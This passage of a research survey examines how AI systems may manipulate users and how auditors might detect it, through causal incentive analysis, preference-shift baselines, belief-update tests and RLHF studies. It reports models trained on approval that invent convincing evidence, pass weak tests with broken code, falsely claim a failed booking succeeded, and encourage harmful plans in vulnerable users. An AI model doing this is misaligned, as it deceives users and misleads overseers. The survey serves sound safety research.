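| The reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predict the user's correction and gather diamonds |

The agent that plans as if nothing will change accepts correction because its plans don't include the correction. In its diagram, no arrows lead from the later reward function to the score it is maximising now. This depends on some assumptions, such as other people being unable to read the agent's reward function. If they could, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

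For the agent that learns what the user wants, feedback affects the score only through the agent's own later actions, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That rules out leading questions but, as the paper points out, not forceful interrogation of the user. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. The paper suggests that the agent learn what the user wants but plan as if nobody will change its learning procedure. It would then have no reason to stop the user replacing that procedure if the learning went wrong.

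The researchers list the conditions under which the designers expect the stored reward function to come to match their intentions, and they define tampering as breaking those conditions. On the grid, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the settings, and nothing else about a move marks it as tampering. For a system that talks to people, the designers would have to say which remarks break the conditions, which is most of the original problem of recognising manipulation.

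### Removing the gain

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove an incentive without deciding which changes in a person would be good. Designers first mark part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. The agent then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

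The designers calculate this credit by simulating an action but giving the delicate part the value it would have had after a default action. In the two-post example, they hold the user's mood at calm. The plain post then scores 0.4 and the inflammatory one 0.3, so the recommender shows the plain post.

Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the agent's calculation holds the person's position fixed, pushing them gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way wouldn't try to confuse a user, but it might still take advantage of a confused answer.

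Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. By assumption, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method added less than 15% to the training time and didn't meaningfully reduce the recommender's accuracy. It slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics.

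The method makes a system safe only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already hear from many sides that want to change them. That reasoning applies less to someone who mostly talks to one assistant. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, and that experiments alone can't determine the quantity the method needs when effects last more than one step, so designers have to simulate it or make further assumptions.

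### How people would have changed anyway

Another approach is to measure how far a system shifts people's preferences from what they would have been without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, estimate this before deployment. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compare this prediction with "natural preference shifts", the changes they would expect if the recommendations were random.

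One measure for recommender systems values the items users choose under a new recommender in two ways, first by the preferences users end up with and then by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The difference between the two values is the part of the recommender's apparent success that depends on having changed users' preferences. A second comparison uses users' initial preferences in place of the naturally developed ones.

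They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The simulation made users more predictable, and so easier to engage, if their preferences moved to certain places. The table gives the total value of users' choices by each set of preferences, for systems trained directly on these users:

| Recommender | Preferences users ended up with | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Gap from natural |
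|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term planner produced the most engagement, but its users would have considered their choices worse than worthless if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty nearly removed this gap but reduced engagement by about 30%. When the researchers had to estimate everything from past records, some scores were quite inaccurate, but the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one.

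This shows that designers can reduce a shift they have chosen to measure, but not that the measure identifies harm, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same quantities they used to judge it. They also built the simulation so that the system would benefit from manipulation, and they had to assume a rule for how people's preferences lead to choices.

The measure has an advantage over averages because it compares each user's choices with that user's own preferences. Suppose a system turns one cat lover into a dog lover and one dog lover into a cat lover. The average preference stays the same, but each user now chooses things they would have disliked, so both changes add to the gap.

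### Which influence is legitimate?

Mentioning the price would also move the heating assistant's user away from a natural baseline. A test that counts flattery as manipulation, but not mentioning the price, must therefore use more than the size of the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four characteristics that definitions of manipulation rely on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

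An incentive to manipulate is the easiest cause to analyse formally, but a system may never learn to act on it. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

Intent is meant to distinguish planned effects from accidental ones. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intent, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something. One way to look for such reasons is to change what an action achieves and see whether the agent adapts. If an assistant stops flattering users once flattery no longer improves its ratings, it was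 probably flattering them to get better ratings.

Recognising manipulation by how an answer was caused is hard with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the situation described to a model may change what it believes or may just prompt it to play a role, and it is difficult to tell which. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that experiments can provide evidence of a causal mechanism behind deceptive behaviour, but that none of the designs it tested could establish that the deceptive objective was the model's own rather than one from outside.

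For a value learner, it may not matter whose objective the manipulation served. An answer distorted by flattery is a poor guide to what the user wants, whether the flattery came from a plan, the training data or an instruction. This question can sometimes be avoided in law too. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that intent can be attributed to a system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

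Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence you know about is persuasion if you agree to it and coercion if you don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative even though they needn't be hidden. This seems right, since you can see that a relative is guilt-tripping you and still give in without being forced. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may encourage them to say yes.

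Deciding whether someone was harmed requires comparing how they fared with how they would otherwise have fared, and judging which outcome is better. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form can raise registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone.

Recent definitions put more weight on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts persuasion as manipulation if it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, gives working rules for deciding when a system has distorted a user's values. Helping users articulate values they already held doesn't count as distortion, nor does changing their view by correcting a factual mistake. Under these rules, the assistant that mentions the price of heating would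 not be distorting the user's values. But someone has to read and judge the conversation to apply the rules, because a causal diagram alone isn't enough to make that judgement.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its site next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of any change. The first question seems more useful as a check on manipulation, because someone the system has won over will probably approve of the change.

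### Every baseline has a cost

Any claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a system that does nothing. By their definition, a policy influences a person if, compared with that baseline, it changes the probabilities of the different ways the person's reward function could develop over time. This definition covers both good and bad influence, so designers still have to choose whose judgement counts when a person's preferences change.

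The next table applies the eight choices they considered to two of their examples. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos at first but would come to want them. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Judge the system by | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Yes | No | Rewards making people easier to please |
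| Their final preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Their initial preferences | No | Yes | Can lock old preferences in |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | No | Yes | Gives up on helping them improve on those |
| Their preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | No | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Their reaction to the next step only | No | Yes | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
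| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This rule avoids having to decide which version is right. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so the system does nothing.

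But the same mathematics also fits other scenarios, including one in which a personal trainer's nudges make a tired user energetic. The rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also prevents the trainer from nudging anyone.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence without forbidding it. If d_t is the size of the change in preferences that the system causes at step t, the rule is

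d_t ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ_t d_t ≤ B

so there is a speed limit, δ_max, and a total budget, B. The baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching program, the right comparison may be with a human tutor and not with silence. This would allow the personal trainer some room, but it allows a flatterer the same room, because the limits apply to the size of a change and not to its quality.

### The robot that randomises answers

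The robot that rewires people to answer "cake" or "death" at random passes a test of averages at even odds. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence catches it, because it follows each person from their starting preferences. Here is how often each combination occurs:

| Before the agent acts, the person favours | Afterwards, the person favours | Honest question | Randomising robot |
|---|---|---|---|
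| Cake | Cake | ½ | ¼ |
| Cake | Death | 0 | ¼ |
| Death | Cake | 0 | ¼ |
| Death | Death | ½ | ¼ |

In both cases, half of people end up favouring cake. But the honest question, like doing nothing, changes nobody's mind, while the robot changes the minds of half of them.

A test for control incentives doesn't detect the robot's manipulation so easily. With the earlier numbers, the agent expects 1.5 points from asking and 1.9 from building the robot. If the robot collected answers without changing anyone's mind, the agent would still expect 1.9 points, because a genuine answer is worth as much to it as a random one. The diagram contains a path from the action through people's minds to the score, but with these numbers the agent gains nothing through that path. It gains by collecting answers at a small penalty in points, and rewiring people's minds is a side effect.

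A path-specific objective that marks people's minds as delicate would therefore still favour the robot, by 1.9 points to 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues warn about this instability. Designers would do better to use the counterfactual repair, which scores the agent by what people would have said. The robot would then score 0.9 points and asking would score 1.5.

The incentive test does catch the chess player that swaps its goals so it can score by losing. If we hold its goals fixed, the gain disappears, so the agent has an incentive to control them. The two causal tests catch different cases, so an auditor who required both an effect and an incentive would miss the robot.

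Both tests need a causal model of how the system's actions affect people, a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, and a variable that represents a person's state of mind. The last is the hardest to supply, because later answers alone don't show who has changed their mind. An auditor could ask people what they think before and after they use the system. Some would have changed their minds anyway, so the auditor would also need to question a similar group who never used it.

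## Can manipulation be found in records of how beliefs change?

If an auditor asks people to state their opinions as probabilities before and after they use a system, the auditor can check the answers against conservation of expected evidence. The auditor can do this without a causal model and without knowing which opinions are true. Economists have run checks like this on forecasters and betting markets, and researchers have more recently run one on language models.

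### Three checks

Suppose an auditor asks users how likely some statement is, lets them talk to an assistant, and then asks again. Call the first probability b and the second c, so the change is d = c − b. If a user is an ideal Bayesian, nothing they knew beforehand can predict d. So for any quantity f that they already knew,

E[f × d] = 0

Different choices of f give different checks. With f = 1, the average change should be zero. With f = b, the change shouldn't depend on the person's starting belief. To check this, the auditor fits the line d = β₀ + β₁b + error and tests whether the slope β₁ is zero.

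The third check uses f = 2b − 1 and asks whether beliefs move more than they settle. It comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement by the squared change, (c − b)², and uncertainty by b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at a belief of ½ and 0 at certainty. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(c − b)² − [b(1 − b) − c(1 − c)] = (2b − 1)(b − c)

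The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the right side averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps shows that this holds for a path of any length.

Take someone whose belief goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.4, then to 0.8. The movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of only 0.09. That looks bad, but the two quantities have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give an example that shows how the average works out. A person starts at ½ and receives two independent reports, each right 75% of the time:

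| Reports | Probability | Path of belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 5/8 | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.9, or 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Disagree | 3/8 | 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.5, or 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A single sequence of beliefs can still be suspicious if it swings enough. For a Bayesian who starts at ½, the expected total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief, is at most 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the total exceeds 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. Five swings between 0.1 and 0.9 would pass that threshold, with a total of 3.2.

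They also prove that no such limit exists in the other direction. If a candidate will win an election unless they make a gaffe, each day without one makes victory slightly more likely, so a rational observer's belief can rise from ½ to 1 in tiny steps, with almost no movement. An assistant that nudged one user's belief upward by half a percentage point a day would produce the same record.

The three checks catch different things. Suppose a third of users start at 0.2, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.8:

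| What happens | Average change | Slope | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 falls to 0.1, 0.8 rises to 0.9 | 0 | ⅓ | −0.04 |
| 0.2 rises to 0.3, 0.8 falls to 0.7 | 0 | −⅓ | 0.04 |
| Half of each group rises by 0.2, half falls by 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform push in the top row shows up only in the average change. No measure flags the bottom row, which could result from honest information or from a system that scrambles opinions in both directions.

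With one "before" and one "after" per person, the movement check is just a mixture of the other two. It becomes more useful with long paths. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people receiving a series of reports, each right 75% of the time, and counted how often each check noticed something wrong in 100 paths:

| Fault | Average change | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly underweights earlier evidence | 3% | 70% |
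| Overreacts to each report | 3% | 62% |
| Starts at 0.6 when 0.5 would be correct | 52% | 6% |

So the check that is good at finding common reasoning errors can barely detect a drift in one direction, which many manipulators would want to produce.

### What a failed check proves

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks how much anyone could conclude from such records even if they were perfect. In the paper's main example, everyone starts out 50% sure that a statement is true. Afterward, a quarter of them are 80% sure and the rest are certain. The average belief has risen from 50% to 95%, and nobody has become less confident.

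Surprisingly, these people could all be good Bayesians. Suppose this is what they expected to hear:

| Message | How often they expected it | How often it came | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Conclusive in favour | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Conclusive against | 0.4375 | 0 | 0 |

They expected an average later belief of 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, as the law requires. They interpreted each message correctly but were wrong about how often each would arrive. Molavi proves that if the possible answers are finite in number and people rule none out, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes's rule, provided people can be wrong about how often messages arrive. Checking for a zero average change is therefore a valid test of Bayesian updating only when people have correct beliefs about the messages they will get.

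Molavi also describes a middle standard, due to Shmaya and Yariv, under which people can misjudge how often a message comes but can't expect one that never comes. If anyone's belief moves, this standard requires some people to end up above the starting belief and some below it, a condition the group in the example fails.

This matters less for detecting manipulation than for judging rationality. An auditor would see this same table if an assistant held back every unfavourable fact and its users didn't suspect it. Users who misjudge their source are as easy to manipulate as users who reason badly, so an auditor would want to know about either.

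Honest evidence can produce the same table, because good evidence for a true statement will move nearly everyone towards believing it. A thousand users who all become more confident that a particular vaccine is safe may simply have read the trial results. The law averages over all the ways the world might have turned out, and a single question reveals only one of them, so the auditor needs many separate questions as well as many people.

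### A score for language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the slope check to language models that reason in writing before answering. They wanted to know whether a model uses its reasoning to find the answer or to justify the answer it started with. Their score is the slope β₁, which is positive when high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall. They call this pattern belief entrenchment.

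In a 2024 paper that He and colleagues cite, Falck, Wang and Holmes had already used the martingale property to test how models learn from material in their prompts. They rejected the hypothesis that this learning is Bayesian.

The 2025 study covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from three domains:

- forecasts of real events, taken from Metaculus and Polymarket
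- value-laden questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue only for their existing view. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

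With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the value-laden questions. Under the same instructions, every model scored higher on the value-laden questions than on forecasting. Each score covers a single step. With a score of 0.103, two lines of reasoning that start at 0.4 and 0.6 would on average be 0.22 apart after one step and, if the slope stayed the same, 0.33 apart after five.

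Debate gave a different picture. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper reviewing under the instruction to argue only for the existing view, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. The reported average of 0.086 for paper reviewing also seems to ignore the minus signs on those three scores. With the signs included, the published scores average 0.057.

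Where answers were available, He and colleagues compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. In chain-of-thought forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it, so the more entrenched setups did worse than always forecasting 50%. This is a correlation across setups, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate it for paper reviewing.

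He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but Molavi proves something weaker. The link between the score and forecasting accuracy doesn't depend on their claim, and is better evidence that the score measures something worth knowing.

### Turning the score on users

The study measures how much models entrench their own views, whereas manipulation means changing someone else's. An auditor could run the same regression on users' beliefs before and after they talk to a system, but the slope alone would be a poor way to detect manipulation.

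If the system raises everyone's belief by 0.1, then d = 0.1 + 0 × b. The whole push goes into the intercept, β₀, and the score is zero. If the system instead moves everyone a fifth of the way to certainty, then d = 0.2 × (1 − b) = 0.2 − 0.2b. The score is −0.2, which looks like the opposite of entrenchment, even though the system has pushed everyone in the same direction. You would expect a positive score from a system that tells each user they were right all along.

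The auditor should therefore look at the average change as well as the slope. Even then, the auditor could miss a shopping assistant that talks people into some products and out of others, because the changes could cancel. The general formula can help here if f is +1 when the assistant's owner profits from a "yes" and −1 when the owner profits from a "no". If the assistant moves people by 0.1 towards the profitable answer, and that answer is "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the plain average is zero but the average of f × d is 0.1.

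This works only if users have already taken into account what f implies about the right answer. If the products that earn the most are also better and users don't know it, honest information will also move users towards them.

Errors in measuring beliefs cause another problem. People don't carry an exact probability around with them, so someone who says 0.6 might have said 0.7 a minute later. Suppose the first answer is the true belief plus random noise with variance σ². When the noise makes the first answer too high, it also makes the change look too low. If the noise in the two answers is independent, the measured slope is

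(β₁ × Var(b) − σ²) / (Var(b) + σ²)

Suppose true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Perfect Bayesians, whose true slope is 0, would then have a measured slope of −0.01 / 0.0725 = −0.14. A group with a true slope of 0.1 would have a measured slope of −0.05, so noise would make real entrenchment look like open-mindedness.

Noise also affects the movement check. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that it adds 2σ² to the apparent movement at each step, because it makes people seem to keep changing their minds. Independent noise doesn't bias the average change if it is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it.

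This kind of noise pushes scores down, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. But their method could have introduced a different error, because the judge received all the reasoning steps in one list. Its instructions were to score each step using only what came before, but if the conclusion influenced its early scores, those scores would predict the later change. Suppose the judge's starting score includes 30% of the change to come, and true changes have a standard deviation of 0.15. With the same spread of starting beliefs as before, a perfect Bayesian would score about 0.07.

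He and colleagues checked the judge against other models and two human raters, and the correlations with GPT-4o ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. These results ease concerns about random error more than concerns about the error at issue here, because the human raters did the task in the same way as the models.

The judge was also told to give its own probability, as an "independent third-party observer", rather than the one the reasoning model seemed to hold. Strictly speaking, the study therefore recorded how reasoning affected a reader's beliefs. That makes it a little more relevant to manipulation than the paper's description suggests, although the reader was another language model.

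### How many conversations an auditor needs

Suppose an assistant shifts beliefs by 0.05 on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.25. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, is

n = (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 196

So about 200 independent conversations would be enough. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would take 1,225. Detecting a slope of 0.1 would take about 780 if starting beliefs vary as much as the changes do.

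These numbers are small for a company with millions of users, but the conversations must be independent, which is hard to achieve. Suppose 200 people discuss ten questions, 20 people to each, and a fifth of the variation in their belief changes comes from which question they discussed. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 conversations then count as about 42 independent ones, and the auditor would need about 940 conversations on 47 questions.

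The auditor also needs a comparison group, which increases the number of people required. To detect the same difference of 0.05 between the assistant's users and people who read a neutral summary, the auditor needs about 390 independent people in each group.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even small departures fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin tested 926,083 of a baseball website's automatic estimates of which team would win. The estimates moved 7% less than they should have, a highly statistically significant difference, although nobody was manipulating the algorithm. With this much data, an auditor has to consider how large a departure is, not just whether there is one.

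### People who fail on their own

People's beliefs depart from the law even when nobody is steering them. Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The volunteers came largely from scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Measurement noise could account for this only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 for someone whose forecast was 50%, which is implausibly large.

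An auditor who treated excess movement as a sign of manipulation would have flagged these forecasters as a group. But each person's excess movement seems to be stable over time. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An auditor could therefore measure how much each person's beliefs normally move and look for a change when that person starts using the system.

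One likely cause of excess movement in beliefs is that people give too little weight to what they already believed. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model this habit and find that it makes beliefs too moderate on average. It may even make someone less confident after seeing supporting evidence. A mild form of it is enough to make beliefs move too much. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, beliefs moved 14% too much when people treated earlier odds of 4 to 1 as about 3.7 to 1, and 66% too much when they treated them as about 3.2 to 1.

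People also learn from sources they know to be worthless. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants repeatedly chose between two options and heard from a computerised agent whether their choice had paid off. One agent always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time, and one did so 50% of the time, so its reports carried no information. The researchers told participants how reliable each agent was and quizzed them on it. In the main study, the 50% agent's reports still influenced people's choices, though an earlier study using a similar task found no evidence of this.

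Participants in the main study also gave more weight to good news than to bad, regardless of how reliable the agent was. If people do the same with beliefs, an honest assistant could fail the simplest check. Suppose it gives good and bad news equally often, and its users raise their belief that things will go well by 0.1 after good news but lower it by 0.05 after bad news. The average change is +0.025, which an auditor would probably detect within about 70 independent conversations.

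Ignorance is probably a more common source of false alarms. In the simulation where people started at 0.6 and should have started at 0.5, their average belief drifted downward even though they handled every report correctly. Teaching people about something they tend to get wrong will produce this same pattern.

When the truth eventually comes out, the auditor can tell teaching from misleading by checking whether people's answers became more accurate. This tests more directly whether the system made the answers a worse guide. Checks based on the law are most useful when nobody knows the truth yet, but the auditor then has the least evidence to explain a failed check.

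### Questions of taste

Some questions have no fixed true answer for people to discover. For example, someone who runs a wine tasting for beginners can predict that most of them will like dry wine more by the end of the evening, and the beginners could have predicted it too. Because their answers to "Do you like dry wine?" shift in a foreseeable direction, any check on the average change will flag the tasting. But nobody has made a mistake, since the beginners' tastes themselves have changed.

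The movement check is even harder to apply to ratings because they aren't probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that the check depends on beliefs having a fixed scale, from 0 to 1, and an event that settles them. When a quantity could take any value, no amount of back-and-forth movement in estimates of it is suspicious in itself. A rating of a person's enthusiasm for jazz from 0 to 100 has end points, but no event settles whether 70 was right.

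This affects how to interpret the high Martingale Scores on r/ChangeMyView. If the judge's number is the probability that an opinion is correct, it shouldn't rise predictably just because the model has reasoned for longer. But if it measures how strongly the reasoning supports the opinion, it could reasonably rise as the model spells out its reasons. He et al. can't use accuracy to decide between these interpretations, because the forum has no answer key. They point instead to the damage that similar scores seem to do in forecasting, and suggest that future work look for other consequences.

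Auditors can sometimes ask users for a prediction instead of asking about their tastes. For example, they could ask people considering a walking holiday, before and after they talk to the assistant, how likely they are to be glad they went, and then ask them when they return whether they are glad. Suppose the conversation raises the average forecast from 50% to 70%. If only half of the travellers turn out to be glad, the assistant oversold the holiday. If 70% are glad, the record would not show whether the assistant told them something true about themselves or changed what they enjoy.

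## What happens when language models are trained on human approval, and which checks notice?

Training a model on approval in a task with known answers directly tests whether approval has become a worse guide to correctness. Researchers did this with human evaluators in 2024, using models far weaker than today's. Another group ran a related experiment with simulated users, and companies have since published evidence from systems in everyday use.

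### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle, with an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

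The group trained small models to score highly on an automatic stand-in for human approval. For questions, they tried one stand-in that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and another that imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This roughly matched how people checked programs in a pilot study, where evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more closely with the two simplest tests (0.59) than with real correctness (0.49).

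People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Wen and colleagues had already dropped people who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed blindly with the model.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' mistakes | Wrong outputs approved |
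|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs.

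Each extra approval adds a mistake if the program is wrong and removes one if it is right. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to broken programs.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. After one program passed four tests, an evaluator was certain that it worked, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set. In question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument.

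The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. The effect was also widespread. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the problem came from training on approval rather than from training in general.

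The group also tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a bad output. This kind of probe had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. Nobody had deliberately trained this model to mislead people, and it may have lacked the kind of internal signal the probe detects.

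So checking against the answer key revealed the problem, but the probe did not detect it. Reading a few examples is usually enough for developers to notice that a model has learned to exploit its reward, but Wen and colleagues doubt it would be enough here, because the outputs would mislead developers too.

### Would a conservation test have noticed?

Suppose an auditor had wanted to check the programming run against conservation of expected evidence. The statement to test is "this program is correct", and the auditor would have needed:

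- evaluators' beliefs before they saw each program
- a forecast of how often they would approve programs if training hadn't made them more convincing
- an independent measure of how many programs were correct

Wen and colleagues had the last two. The model's approval rate before training serves as the forecast, and the full set of tests measures correctness. But they asked evaluators for their confidence only after showing them a program, and the answers weren't really probabilities. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict paid $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" always paid $2. Someone who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure".

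The researchers did this deliberately to discourage people from being noncommittal, and they warn readers not to treat the answers as true probabilities. An auditor would need a payment rule under which people earn the most by stating the probability they actually believe.

With such a rule and a prior for each program, the test would probably have flagged a problem. If each extra approval reflects a move from 25% to 75% confidence, a 14.3-point rise in approval raises average confidence by about 7 percentage points. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 30 points, an auditor needs about 280 independent judgements of each model for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The study covered 250 problems, which is close to that number, although ten evaluators can't supply 250 fully independent judgements.

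The alarm would have been hard to interpret, though. The evaluators didn't know which model had written a program, so they should have started with the same belief for both. If training had produced more working programs and the evaluators had noticed, their confidence would have risen too. Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of policies has the same problem, as it did with the true and invented heating prices. An auditor with the answer key can tell better programs from more misleading ones, and can simply count how many wrong programs people approve.

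Average approval also hid much of the change in the first question-answering run, where it rose by only 6.0 points while evaluators' mistakes rose by 15.6. If the share of right answers stayed the same, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by 4.8, both as shares of all answers, so the two changes partly cancelled. An auditor looking only at average approval would have seen the smallest effect in the run where evaluators' mistakes increased most.

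Wen and colleagues didn't run a conservation test. The Martingale Score comes closest to one, but it doesn't measure how a model trained on human approval influences the people who give that approval.

### Finding the users who can be won over

A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will rate its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with that information.

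The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and used the new version in the next round. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

At first, every simulated user rewarded some form of bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

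Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible, describing them in the background information as independent and the rest as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't call anybody gullible.

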